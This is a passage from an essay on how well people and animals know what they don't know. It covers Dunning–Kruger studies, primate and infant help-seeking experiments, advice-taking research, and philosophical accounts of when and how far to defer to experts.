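Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar study with 3,515 people and one of the logic studies with 3,543. Each test had 20 questions, and people estimated their total score at the end. The researchers compared two mathematical models of these estimates. In both, people start with an expectation of how well they will do and adjust it according to which answers seem to have been right. Someone who expects to do fairly well and can't tell how the test went can reasonably guess a middling score. Poor performers will then overestimate themselves even if they can judge their own answers as well as everyone else can.

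The models differ in how often people misjudge whether an answer was right. In the best version of the equal-insight model, everybody misjudges 40% of the grammar answers. In the other model, the share falls from 45% for someone with no right answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. For logic, the share in this model falls from 50%, the same as guessing, to 35%. Statistical tests strongly favoured this model for both subjects.

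But letting insight vary with score reduced the model's squared errors by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic, a difference that a study with thousands of people can detect. Luck may also explain part of the improvement. Someone who guesses every answer on a 20-question test with five options per question will get about 4 right, so differences between very low scores are mostly luck, and we wouldn't expect people's estimates to track them closely. Jansen and colleagues also inferred how well people judged single answers from their estimates of their total scores, rather than asking about each answer.

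In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested 151 students and graduates on puzzles that involved choosing which of two shapes completed a pattern. The first 48 puzzles measured their skill. On the next 90, they rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. At the end, they also estimated their rank and overall score. The study was a registered report, which means that the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data.

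Less skilled people overestimated their rank more, which is the familiar pattern. Poor performers had lower sensitivity than good performers. They also had a lower bias, meaning they were less confident. There was no clear link between performance and efficiency.

The researchers then estimated how much each factor contributed to the pattern. For rank, differences in performance accounted for all of it, while the measures of metacognition worked slightly in the opposite direction. The result for performance follows partly from the method, because they calculated each person's error by subtracting performance from their estimate. The result for metacognition is more informative, because on the dual-burden account poor insight should have made the pattern stronger.

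Their results for overall scores also support the statistical explanation. On a scale where 0 meant chance performance and 100 meant a perfect score, people scored 77.5 on average but estimated their scores at 62.4. Because the typical estimate was now too low, the highest scorers made the largest errors, as in the example where everybody guesses 3.

In the 2026 study, McIntosh and colleagues gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false questions about viruses, vaccines and probability, such as whether antibiotics can kill viruses. People who knew less were again less confident, and their confidence differed less between right and wrong answers. People more sceptical of official accounts of Covid knew somewhat less on average and were slightly less confident. But only 21 people leaned towards scepticism overall, too few to learn much about committed sceptics.

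| Study | What people judged | Sensitivity of poor performers | Their efficiency | Their confidence in each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Total score out of 20 | Lower, inferred from totals | Not measured | Not measured |
| McIntosh and colleagues (2022) | Each of 90 puzzles, then rank and overall score | Lower | No clear difference | Lower |
| McIntosh and colleagues (2026) | Each of 30 answers | Lower | Not measured | Lower |

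All three studies therefore suggest that poor performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Jansen and colleagues' results suggest that this makes them overestimate themselves, while the 2022 study suggests that it doesn't. But the effect in Jansen and colleagues' larger study was so small that the 2022 study, with 151 people, could easily have missed it. Either way, it seems that most of the pattern can be explained without a special lack of insight among the least competent.

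### Is their confidence low enough?

Poor performers can be less confident than good performers and still be overconfident, for example if they feel 70% sure but are right only half the time. Measuring metacognitive bias can't reveal this overconfidence, because it shows how confident people are relative to each other, regardless of their accuracy.

In the 2022 study, the worst performers did barely better than chance but rated their answers about 2.3 out of 4 on average. McIntosh and colleagues deny that this was too high. They note that the best performers gave their wrong answers about the same rating, and that people may avoid a rating of 1 because it seems to mean they are sure the answer is wrong. Their argument is plausible, but the comparison leaves out any puzzles that the best performers rated 2 and got right. If there were many of those, a 2 from the best performers meant a better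 than even chance of being right. Asking people for percentages would let researchers check their calibration directly.

Even so, the typical poor performer in these studies is closer to agent A, which gave all its answers the same moderate confidence, than to agent C, which was 99% sure of everything. Most poor performers therefore seem closer to the people in the borderlands that Olympiodorus described, who are unsure whether they know, than to those who, in Socrates' words, think they know.

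Someone like this has a reason to ask for help but can't easily tell which answers need it. If he decides by judging how well he is doing overall, he may not ask at all, since people's overall estimates are often too optimistic. It would be better to ask him how sure he is of each answer.

### When the wrong answer feels right

Helen has a definite rule, so she isn't in the borderlands, but her rule is wrong. McIntosh and colleagues allow for cases like hers, in which people give wrong answers with high confidence because they follow a mistaken rule.

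Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles may be one of these cases. The top quarter of students solved all ten and the bottom quarter almost none, which suggests that many students applied a single rule throughout, whether or not it was correct. When the untrained students in the bottom quarter reviewed their answers, they correctly judged only 3.5 out of ten as right or wrong. Students who merely lacked insight should have judged about half correctly by guessing, so these students probably took their wrong answers for right ones.

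Coutinho, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, studied such errors by giving 169 students in Abu Dhabi seven trick questions and asking them to estimate their scores. One question was what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. Many people initially think "first", but the answer is second. Among the low scorers, tempting wrong answers like "first" predicted overestimation better than other wrong answers did. Subtracting actual scores from estimates can't by itself explain the difference, because either kind of mistake lowers the score by one point. But the seven questions didn't measure a single ability very consistently, so the result needs repeating with a better test.

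Coutinho and colleagues suggest that people trust an answer that comes to mind quickly. If so, overconfidence depends on whether a question has a tempting wrong answer as well as on how competent the person is. A good doctor could be as certain as Helen about one wrong dose and right about nearly all the others.

Paul's problem is different again, because rating each answer doesn't reveal answers or questions that a person never thought of. Dunning describes an experiment with Boggle, a game in which players look for words in a grid of letters. After three puzzles, players thought they had missed 18 words on average, but they had missed 154. Their guesses were unrelated to the real number, and the missed words didn't affect how they rated their performance until the researchers pointed them out.

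## Do people and animals ask for help when they know they do not know?

Socrates assumes that people who see their own ignorance will defer to someone who knows, as Alcibiades leaves his dinner to the cook and the ship to the helmsman. Psychologists have tested versions of this assumption. Some monkeys and apes hold back or look for more information when they lack an answer, and some infants turn to a parent before they can say that they have forgotten something. Adults also look for more information when they feel unsure, but they usually give the advice they receive less weight than they should.

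### Monkeys that turn down a test

In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton describes an experiment he published in 2001. Rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from a set. Hampton lengthened the delay until the monkeys did better than chance but still made mistakes. On some trials, after the delay but before the set appeared, a monkey could choose whether to take the test. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining the test earned a less attractive food for certain. On other trials, the monkey had to take the test.

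The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the ones they had to take. If they had declined at random, their accuracy should have been the same on both, so they must have declined more often when their memory was poor. They also declined more often after longer delays. When Hampton showed them no picture at all, they declined the great majority of the tests.

These monkeys abstained, as Tom does if he writes no prescription. Animals can also seek information. In another experiment that Hampton describes, researchers put food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes while chimpanzees and orangutans could see and sometimes not. The apes could bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one, and they did so more often when they hadn't seen where the food went. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) add in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that when looking took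 more effort, apes looked less often when they didn't need to but still looked when they did.

### Did they only learn what to avoid?

A 1995 study of a dolphin shows why many researchers doubted such results. The dolphin learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one, and the dolphin used it most for tones close to 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to tell apart. The dolphin may have sensed that it was unsure, but it had also earned the fewest rewards for those tones, so it might have learned to avoid them instead.

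Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, show how well this kind of explanation can work. A macaque had to classify a box of dots on a screen as sparse or dense, with 60 possible densities. It could also skip to the next trial without a reward or a penalty. Over about 3,000 trials, it skipped most often near the middle of the range, where sparse and dense were hardest to tell apart.

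They then simulated an animal that learns only from rewards and penalties. Its tendency to answer "sparse" or "dense" weakens towards the middle of the scale, where those answers have often led to penalties, while its tendency to skip is the same across the scale. It makes whichever response is strongest. The simulation's response rates differed from the macaque's by less than two percentage points on average.

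Smith and colleagues don't accept that this settles the matter. They describe a rival model with the same number of adjustable parameters, in which the animal monitors its confidence and skips a trial when its confidence is low. This model also predicts skipping in the middle, so we can't determine what the animal is doing from a close fit to the data alone.

*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* reports that monkeys still declined the hardest trials when they got feedback only after a whole block of trials, which made it difficult to link a penalty to a particular picture. Le Pelley (2012) replied in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals* that simple reinforcement learning could explain even this.

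Hampton's memory experiment is harder to explain this way. He used new pictures every day, and on trials without a picture there was nothing for the monkeys to avoid. They chose whether to take the test before seeing it, so they couldn't have been reacting to hesitation over the answers. Hampton still allows that they might have noticed something more general, such as that they were inattentive.

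A different objection to the tube experiments is that an animal that knows where the food is will reach for it at once, while one that doesn't has no strong urge to reach anywhere and may look around by default. If so, better food should strengthen the urge to reach and reduce looking. Subias and colleagues report that this didn't happen with apes or macaques. In one study, apes did more unnecessary looking when the food was better, though they may enjoy looking at it.

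Subias and colleagues conclude that researchers now agree that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes. The evidence on capuchin monkeys is unclear. It is also hard to tell whether an uncertain animal knows that it is uncertain, because a monkey with a weak memory might feel anxious and decline the test without being aware of its memory.

Some of the best evidence against a simpler explanation comes from monkeys with an impaired region at the front of the brain. They sometimes behaved as if they didn't know things they did know, which suggests that judging a memory is partly separate from having it. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* suggests looking at what an animal searches for. If it searches specifically for the information it lacks, it may know what it doesn't know, as Tom does when he looks up the dose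 for light patients.

For Socrates' purposes, it may not matter much whether the monkeys have recognised their ignorance in the full sense. Even anxiety can prevent mistakes if it comes at the right times.

### Infants who turn to a parent

Declining a test is different from entrusting it to somebody else. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don’t know*, came closer to the helmsman case by adapting the monkey experiments for 80 infants aged 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes and hid both boxes behind a curtain for 3 to 12 seconds. The infant then pointed to a box and got the toy if it was there. On some trials the experimenter hid the toy behind the curtain, so the infant couldn't know where it was.

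Half the infants had learned during training that they could ask a parent for help instead of pointing. When these infants did point, they were right 66% of the time. The other infants, whose parents didn't respond to them, were right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Infants who could ask for help pointed to the wrong box less often than those who could not, but both groups pointed to the right box on about the same share of all trials. If having a parent join in had just made the task more exciting, the infants who could ask should have pointed to the right box more often. Goupil and colleagues conclude that the infants asked in order to avoid mistakes.

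This result is slightly puzzling. An infant who has forgotten where the toy is and guesses will be right half the time, so asking instead of guessing should remove as many right answers as wrong ones. That is roughly what happened when the infants hadn't seen the toy being hidden, but when they had seen it, only the wrong answers became less common. They may have had faint memories that were more informative than a guess. Or the task may have been a little more exciting after all, which would have made up for the lucky guesses they lost.

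Learning from rewards is a less plausible explanation here than for the monkeys. The infants had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and they didn't ask more often as the experiment went on. Among those who asked at least once in each condition, requests were more common when they hadn't seen the toy being hidden and after longer delays. Some infants in the other group also turned to their parents, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones.

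However, 14 of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did. They were right 56% of the time, no better than the infants without the option, while those who asked were right on 72% of the trials they answered themselves. Goupil and colleagues consider whether the 14 always felt sure, but these infants may also not have understood the option, or may have been less comfortable turning to a parent. So we can't tell from the experiment whether they failed to notice their ignorance, like Helen, or noticed it and still didn't ask.

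Toddlers also try to get information or help from their carers outside the laboratory, and *Growing Communicators* observed them doing so about five times an hour. Yet children under four often misjudge their own knowledge when adults ask them about it in words, and they tend to overestimate it. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* argues that three-year-olds can do better if adults ask in the right way.

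An experiment with apes and children resembles Alcibiades' conversation with Socrates. Subias and colleagues describe how the apes and children chose the box with the larger reward, then saw the boxes from another side, through lenses that made the rewards look larger or smaller. When the new view contradicted their choice, apes and five-year-olds looked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds didn't. Contradictory evidence therefore prompted some of them to look for more information after they had made up their minds.

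### Does feeling unsure make people look again?

People usually feel less sure and make more mistakes when a question is hard. If they then look for more information, the cause could be their low confidence or the difficulty of the question. To separate the two, researchers have to change people's confidence while keeping their accuracy the same.

Psychologists asked people to judge the average colour of a display. In some displays the average was only slightly to one side, while in others it was clearer but the individual colours varied a lot. The researchers matched the two kinds so that people were right equally often, but people were less confident about the variable displays. When 20 people could get more information before answering, they did so more often for these displays. A second, preregistered experiment with 50 people had the same result.

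This is better evidence of a causal effect than a simple correlation, because the researchers chose which displays people saw. But they could change confidence only by changing the display, and a confusing mixture of colours might make people look again for some other reason. *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* tested this statistically in an experiment where people could choose to see a display again. Confidence helped predict their choices even after the analysis allowed for the colours and for people's accuracy and response times. The variability of the colours no longer had a statistically significant effect, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold, so it may still matter a little.

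If people look for information when they feel unsure, too much confidence will stop them looking when they should. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* found a possible example in an experiment on diagnosing diseases. People who had received a little relevant knowledge asked for more information less often than people who had received none, by 15 percentage points, and less often than people who had received more, by 22 points. The groups with no knowledge and with more knowledge did not clearly differ. Similarly, a doctor who once read half a page about paracetamol and body weight might be less likely to check the dose than one who had read nothing.

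Some people also search for less information than others when they are equally unsure. In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, people judged which of two flickering boxes contained more dots and said how confident they were. They could then give up points to see a clearer display, which always favoured the right answer. More dogmatic people were less willing to see the clearer display.

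Dogmatism is roughly the opposite of *intellectual humility*, the readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. The study doesn't show that humility makes people look for more evidence, or that teaching it would, because the researchers measured people's existing dogmatism without changing it. People who dislike searching might become dogmatic because they seldom come across evidence against their views, or another trait, such as impatience, might explain both.

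### Getting advice and not using it

People are also more likely to ask others for advice when they are less confident. *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (2021) found that confidence guided both whether people asked for advice and how they used it, although individuals differed considerably. Most people in *judge–adviser* experiments defer much less than Socrates would expect, since he would have an unsure person let a better-informed adviser decide.

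A participant, the judge, first estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and can revise the first one. Researchers calculate the *weight of advice* as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the judge first says 300 kilometres, the adviser says 400 and the judge changes to 330, the weight given to the advice is 30/100, or 30%. A judge who ignores the advice gives it a weight of 0%, and one who adopts it fully gives it 100%.

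In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets on 17,296 people. On average, judges gave advisers a weight of 37% when the adviser's description suggested nothing about their quality, 32% when it suggested poor advice, and 48% when it suggested good advice.

Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational weight. To see why, suppose that judge and adviser are equally accurate and that their errors are independent, and count the expected squared error of either estimate as 1. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the expected squared error of the final estimate is

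(1 − w)² + w²

This is lowest at w = 0.5, where it is 0.5, but at w = 0.37 it is still only about 0.53. If judges always moved 37% of the way, their reluctance would make them only slightly less accurate.

*Seeking advice* notes that people often choose either their own estimate or the advice instead of combining the two. If a judge adopts the advice completely in 37% of cases and ignores it in the rest, the average weight on advice is still 37%, but the expected squared error is 1, the same as with no advice. This is because the two estimates are equally good, so switching between them doesn't reduce the error. The average weight can therefore fail to reflect most of the loss in accuracy.

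The best weight to give advice also depends on how good the adviser is. If the adviser's expected squared error is half the judge's, the best weight is two thirds, well above the 48% that people gave to apparently good advisers. If it is twice the judge's, the best weight is one third, so 32% could be close to right for a poor adviser.

The loss is greater when there are several advisers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that the total weight people give to others' opinions is about the same whether there are two, four or eight of them. With eight independent advisers who are each as good as the judge, the judge's own estimate should get only a ninth of the weight, and the expected squared error could fall to 0.11 times that of the judge alone. If the judge gives the eight a total weight of 37%, split equally, the error falls only to about 0.41 times that of the judge alone.

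These experiments are mostly about people who are unsure whether they know, because the judges had to give their own estimate before they saw the advice. Somebody like Tom, who has no answer of his own, may find it easier to accept the pharmacist's.

### Why people prefer their own view

Yaniv's explanation is that people have access to their own thoughts but not to anybody else's. A judge who estimates a distance at 300 kilometres may remember that the journey took three hours, but sees the adviser's number without the reasons for it. Bailey and colleagues cite evidence that people take more advice when they think they know little or when the question is hard. This fits Yaniv's explanation, since they would then have fewer reasons of their own. But people simply trying to be accurate would do the same, so we can't infer much about the cause from this evidence.

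Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, also emphasise how advisers get their reputations. According to Bailey and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people give more weight to the risk of bad advice than to the benefit of good advice, and so treat an average adviser much like a bad one. The small difference between 37% and 32% fits this account, though people may have learned little from the descriptions.

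People may also discount advice out of pride, because they want to be independent and think well of themselves. Bailey and colleagues did not find that people in more individualistic countries take less advice, as we might expect if pride were a cause. However, Nautilus' *Can I Give You Some Advice* describes a study in several societies in which people preferred to rely on their own thinking, more strongly in societies that value independence. Participants in that study said how they would approach a dilemma, while the judge–adviser experiments measured what people did with advice they already had. The participants also expected other people to be as likely to follow a friend's advice as to think things through alone, so they seem to have seen the value of advice mainly for others.

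People may also discount advice in the laboratory because it is a sensible habit elsewhere. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that being too trusting can do serious harm outside the experiment. Advisers may have interests of their own, or may never have checked what they say. The doctors on Dora's ward would have done better to discount the reassurance they took from the pharmacist's signature. Even one-year-olds seem to have some sense of which advisers to trust. *I don't know but I know who to ask* (2020) reports that they look to knowledgeable adults for information.

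### The cost of saying "I don't know"

Asking for help also reveals that a person needs it, which could stop people from asking. But revealing this need can't be the main reason people underweight advice in the experiments, because most judges and advisers were anonymous to each other, and many judges received advice without asking.

Suppose Tom is 70% sure of a dose and the pharmacist would be right 95% of the time. By the hand-over rule, Tom should ask unless asking is at least a quarter as bad as a mistake. For the patient, a few minutes' delay is not nearly that bad. But Tom may also care about looking incompetent in front of a colleague. He would suffer that embarrassment himself, whereas a wrong dose would mostly harm the patient. He could therefore decide to guess even though he knows he is ignorant.

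Some economists argue that a certain amount of embarrassment about asking for advice is useful. In their model, a decision-maker has some information of her own and can ask advisers for more. If asking doesn't affect her reputation, she may ask so often that her advisers have less incentive to tell her the truth. If asking makes her look less well informed, she asks only when she is really in doubt, and her advisers give her better information. The model shows that this could happen, but not whether real workplaces have too much embarrassment or too little.

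A hospital could remove the embarrassment by requiring every doctor to check certain doses with the pharmacist, so that asking would reveal nothing about the person who asked. This would help Tom, and it would also make Helen and Paul ask, which they would never have done otherwise. But the pharmacist would get the same question from doctors who knew the answer and doctors who didn't, and might stop thinking carefully about each request.

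## Whom should one trust, and how far?

Tom knows that he doesn't know the dose, so he asks Ruth and Helen. Ruth says 500 milligrams, Helen says one gram, and both sound sure. He can't check their answers by working out the dose himself, or he wouldn't have needed to ask. In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates argues that people without medical knowledge can't even tell a real doctor from a quack.

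### Why only a doctor could test a doctor

Socrates is talking with Critias, who has suggested that temperance is the knowledge of what one knows and doesn't know. Socrates doubts that someone who had only this knowledge could use it to judge a doctor:

1. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge because it is about health and disease.
2. So to find out whether a man knows medicine, we have to examine whether what he says and does about health and disease is right.
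3. Only someone who knows medicine can judge that.
4. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a man who pretends to be one, or who wrongly thinks he is.

This threatens the advice in the *First Alcibiades* to leave what we don't know to people who do. Socrates describes how well a city would run if everybody followed that advice, with no errors in any household or public office. But if his argument is right, we have to learn a subject ourselves before we can find the people who know it.

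The third step is the weakest. A patient who can't judge a prescription can often judge whether he got better. A single case is poor evidence, since many people recover without treatment and some die despite the best treatment. But the patient's ability to judge the result suggests that a novice isn't entirely helpless.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice can do when two apparent experts disagree and he has no opinion of his own that he could use to judge between them. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a novice may still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He lists five places to look for them:

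- the arguments that the two experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- how people who know the field rate them, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support her conclusion, but he can follow a debate. If Ruth answers everything Helen says, and Helen can't answer Ruth, that is some evidence that Ruth knows more. Goldman warns that quick and smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks a novice can't tell these two signs apart. In public disputes about climate change, he expects a well-prepared industry spokesman to outshine a real scientist every time, unless the scientist is also a good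 debater.

Agreement among experts looks more promising, but its value depends on how they came to agree. Suppose Tom thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient needs the lower dose. A doctor then tells him that the patient needs it. This doctor would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, so her opinion doubles the odds, and Tom should now be about 67% sure. If a second, equally reliable doctor independently reaches the same view, the odds double again and Tom should be 80% sure. But if the second doctor simply repeats whatever the first one says, Tom should stay at 67%.

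Suppose the second doctor agrees with the first 60% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong. She isn't a slavish follower, but her agreement still adds no evidence. Goldman shows that it counts as extra evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first doctor's right answers than with the wrong ones. So a small group of experts who have each checked the question can outweigh a large group who follow a leader. He thinks this is why a novice shouldn't believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists.

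Dora's doctors overlooked this when they took comfort from her family doctor's prescription and the pharmacist's signature.

Levy objects that it takes expertise to judge whether experts are independent enough. Scientists rightly depend on each other all the time. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and members of a large team can't repeat each other's work. People who reject climate science accuse its supporters of groupthink, and an outsider would need to know a lot about the field to tell whether its members defer to each other too much.

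Goldman treats ratings and qualifications as another form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. If a whole profession is mistaken, it will certify people who have learned the same mistake. He mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had many credentials but much less expertise.

Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of this gap may be innocent, since companies may pay for analyses of drugs they already expect to do well. The gap is still a good reason to be more careful with company-funded analyses. A bias that everyone in a field shares is harder for an outsider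 to notice, because there are no unbiased experts in the field for comparison.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, and he also uses them to answer the *Charmides*. Only an astronomer can work out now that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that the car starts after the mechanic has worked on it. A novice can therefore check answers that he could never have produced. An expert is unlikely to have been right by luck if he had to choose among thousands of possible answers, as a doctor does when choosing a medicine.

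Once we have identified a few experts this way, we can rely on them to train and recommend others. Levy argues that criteria like Goldman's only extend trust that people already have, and that people who start by trusting the wrong sources will apply the criteria badly. This seems right about arguments and agreement. Track records are less vulnerable, since someone can check an eclipse prediction without trusting anybody. But most of us only hear about experts' successes from other people, so we still have to decide whom to believe. As Goldman admits, a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

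A track record also helps only if mistakes are visible. Most of Helen's patients weigh more than 50 kilograms, so she usually gets the dose right. When she gives a light patient too much, the patient will probably suffer no visible harm, as in nearly all the incidents Ireland's health service counted. So Tom could work beside Helen for years without seeing anything wrong.

Mizrahi is more sceptical about experts in general. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he argues that experts making judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely than novices to be right, and are prone to much the same biases. This may be true of some long-range forecasts, but it is hard to believe about eclipses or engines. Goldman holds that an expert must have many true beliefs about a subject and be able to use them to answer new questions. So if Mizrahi is right about some field,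 some people with expert job titles in it aren't experts, and a novice has more reason to ask for a track record.

### Confident advisers

When people don't know someone's track record, they often go by that person's confidence. In experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and other psychologists published in 2007, people found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones. But when a witness turned out to have made a mistake, it hurt their credibility more if they had been confident about that part of the testimony. A hesitant witness could even end up more credible than a confident one who had made the same mistake.

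This is a sensible way to treat a stranger, because most people are more confident when they know something. It also lets an overconfident adviser keep her influence until someone discovers her mistakes, and Helen's are hard to discover. Tom would learn more by asking her about doses he already knows, including some she is likely to find difficult. If she is as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones, he can stop treating her confidence as evidence.

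### Copying an expert's opinions

Suppose Tom has found an expert. How closely should he follow her? The most obvious rule is *Reflection*: if you learn that the expert gives a claim a probability of 70%, you should give it 70% too. In symbols, if π is your probability and P is the expert's, then

π(q | P(q) = t) = t

Reflection in its full form covers all the expert's opinions at once. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better* why it fails for a *modest expert*, an expert who isn't certain of being the one to trust.

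Suppose that one of two consultants, Ines and Omar, is the better judge of doses, or "the expert", and Tom thinks each is equally likely to be the expert. Ines is 90% sure that she is the expert, and Omar is 80% sure that he is. Tom then learns that the expert's opinions are Ines's. Since Omar's opinions are different, Tom can be certain that Ines is the expert. But Reflection requires him to adopt all her opinions, including her 90% confidence that she is the expert, and he can't be both 100% and 90% sure of the same thing. So nobody can satisfy Reflection while thinking that the expert might be modest, meaning less than certain of being the expert, although it seems reasonable to trust someone who has a few doubts about herself.

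*New Reflection* fixes this problem by requiring you to adopt the opinions that the expert *would* have if she learned that she was the expert. Ines would then be certain that she is the expert, as Tom is, so there is no conflict.

New Reflection also permits deference to people whom nobody should trust. Suppose instead that Ines and Omar are each 80% sure that the *other* one is the expert. Tom still thinks each is equally likely to be the expert. If he learns that the expert's opinions are Ines's, he becomes certain that Ines is the expert, and so would Ines if she learned the same thing. The same goes for Omar, so Tom satisfies New Reflection. But if Tom has to choose one of them to treat a difficult patient, he would do better to toss a coin than to let the expert choose, because whichever of them is the expert will choose the other.

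Dorst and colleagues grant that this arrangement may never occur in some things we might defer to, such as objective chances. But it can occur in people's opinions, and a theory of deference ought to imply that Tom shouldn't defer to people whose opinions are arranged this way.

One can't repair the theory by requiring Tom's probability to equal the average of what he thinks the expert's might be, because that rule gets both cases wrong. With the self-doubting pair, the expert gives Ines either 20% or 80%, which averages to Tom's own 50%, so Tom would count as deferring. With the first pair, the expert gives Ines either 90% or 20%, which averages to 55%, so Tom wouldn't count as deferring, even though the expert in that pair always picks the right person.

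### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that to defer to someone is to prefer that she make your decisions for you, using her probabilities and your goals. They show that this is equivalent to a rule about opinions, which they call *Total Trust*. If you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is *at least* a certain number, your own estimate should also be at least that number:

E(X | expert's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t

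Here E is your own estimate, and the rule has to hold for every quantity X and every threshold t. Probabilities are a special case, in which X is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false.

The first pair of consultants passes because, if Tom learns that the expert is at least 90% sure that Ines is the expert, he becomes 100% sure that she is. The self-doubting pair fails because, if he learns that the expert is at least 80% sure that Ines is the expert, he can infer that Omar is the expert, so his probability for Ines drops to zero.

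A choice between a gamble and a sure £10 shows why the rule matches a preference about decisions. The expert will take the gamble if she expects it to pay at least £10. If you totally trust her, learning that she expects at least £10 would make you expect at least £10 too, so you have no objection to her taking it. If she turns it down, you would also expect it to pay no more than £10. If you don't totally trust her, you would object for some gamble and some sum. The full proof covers choices among any finite number of options.

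The rule has to cover quantities as well as probabilities. Dorst had proposed a version for probabilities only and conjectured that it would be enough, but Husic and Fitelson found a counterexample. In it, someone follows the expert at every probability threshold, but expects to lose 0.26 on a gamble that the expert would accept whatever her opinions turned out to be. The person thinks the gamble has a 17% chance of paying 29, a 56% chance of losing 3 and a 27% chance of losing 13.

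Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every proper measure of accuracy, meaning every measure that rewards honesty. A single measure isn't enough. Suppose Tom thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a rare disease. A specialist will be certain if the patient has it, but will give it a probability of 40% if she doesn't. Tom expects a Brier score of 0.16 for his own estimate and 0.128 for the specialist's, and lower scores are better. But suppose a treatment is worth giving whenever the chance of the disease is above 30%. The specialist would give it to every such patient, while Tom, who thinks 80% of them don't need it, would rather give it to none.

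This example simplifies one by Dorst and colleagues, who take such cases as a reason to accept many measures of accuracy. Someone who thinks the Brier score is the only correct measure could instead conclude that we can expect a person to be more accurate than we are and still not want her to decide.

Dorst and colleagues prove that an expert deserves trust only if her opinions are some average of what she would think if she were sure of being the expert and what the other candidates think. In the first pair, Ines gives herself a 90% chance of being the expert, which lies between 100% and the 20% that Omar gives her. In the self-doubting pair, she gives herself 20%, which is lower than both 100% and Omar's 80%. An expert may therefore ignore her colleagues' doubts or largely share them, but she can't doubt herself more than they do and still deserve trust.

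### A forecaster who is better than you

Trust can differ from Reflection even if the expert has no doubts about herself. Suppose Alice forecasts rain, and you expect her next 100 forecasts to turn out like this:

| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Chance of rain once you hear her forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 25% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 0% |

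It rains on 40 of the 100 days, so before you hear a forecast, you think the chance of rain is 40%. When Alice says 75%, you move only to 70%, because you think she exaggerates a little. But you still trust her about rain, because it rains on 31 (77.5%) of the 40 days when she says at least 75%, and on only 9 (15%) of the 60 days when she says at most 25%.

Suppose somebody offers you a bet every day that pays £28 if it rains and costs you £72 if it doesn't. It is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 72%. If you decide on your prior opinion of 40%, you will always refuse, and neither win nor lose anything. If Alice decides for you, she will take the bet whenever she says 75% or 100%. You can expect to lose £60 on the 75% days and you will win £280 on the 100% days, so you come out £220 ahead. This bet is one of the worst for trusting Alice, because the 72% threshold falls in the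 narrow gap between her 75% and your 70%, but you would still rather let her decide than decide on your prior opinion.

You could do better still by listening to her forecast and then deciding for yourself, taking the bet only on the days when she says 100%. You would win £280. So even when someone is a much better forecaster than you, you can still have something useful to add.

This can happen because you trust Alice only about rain, and not about her own forecasts. If you trusted her about everything, you would also have to let her decide whether you take a bet that is cancelled unless she says 75%. She would accept it on the same terms, and you would expect to lose. Dorst and colleagues show that if you totally trust someone on every question, and are sure that she has no doubts about being the expert, you must follow Reflection.

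Most trust is limited to particular questions. We rely on a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but don't ask her whether to throw out last week's bananas. As Dorst and colleagues observe, we may trust our political opponents about what their favourite news channel reports without trusting them about whether it is true. The craftsmen whom Socrates questioned would likewise deserve trust about their crafts but not about everything else.

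### Should an expert's word replace your own reasons?

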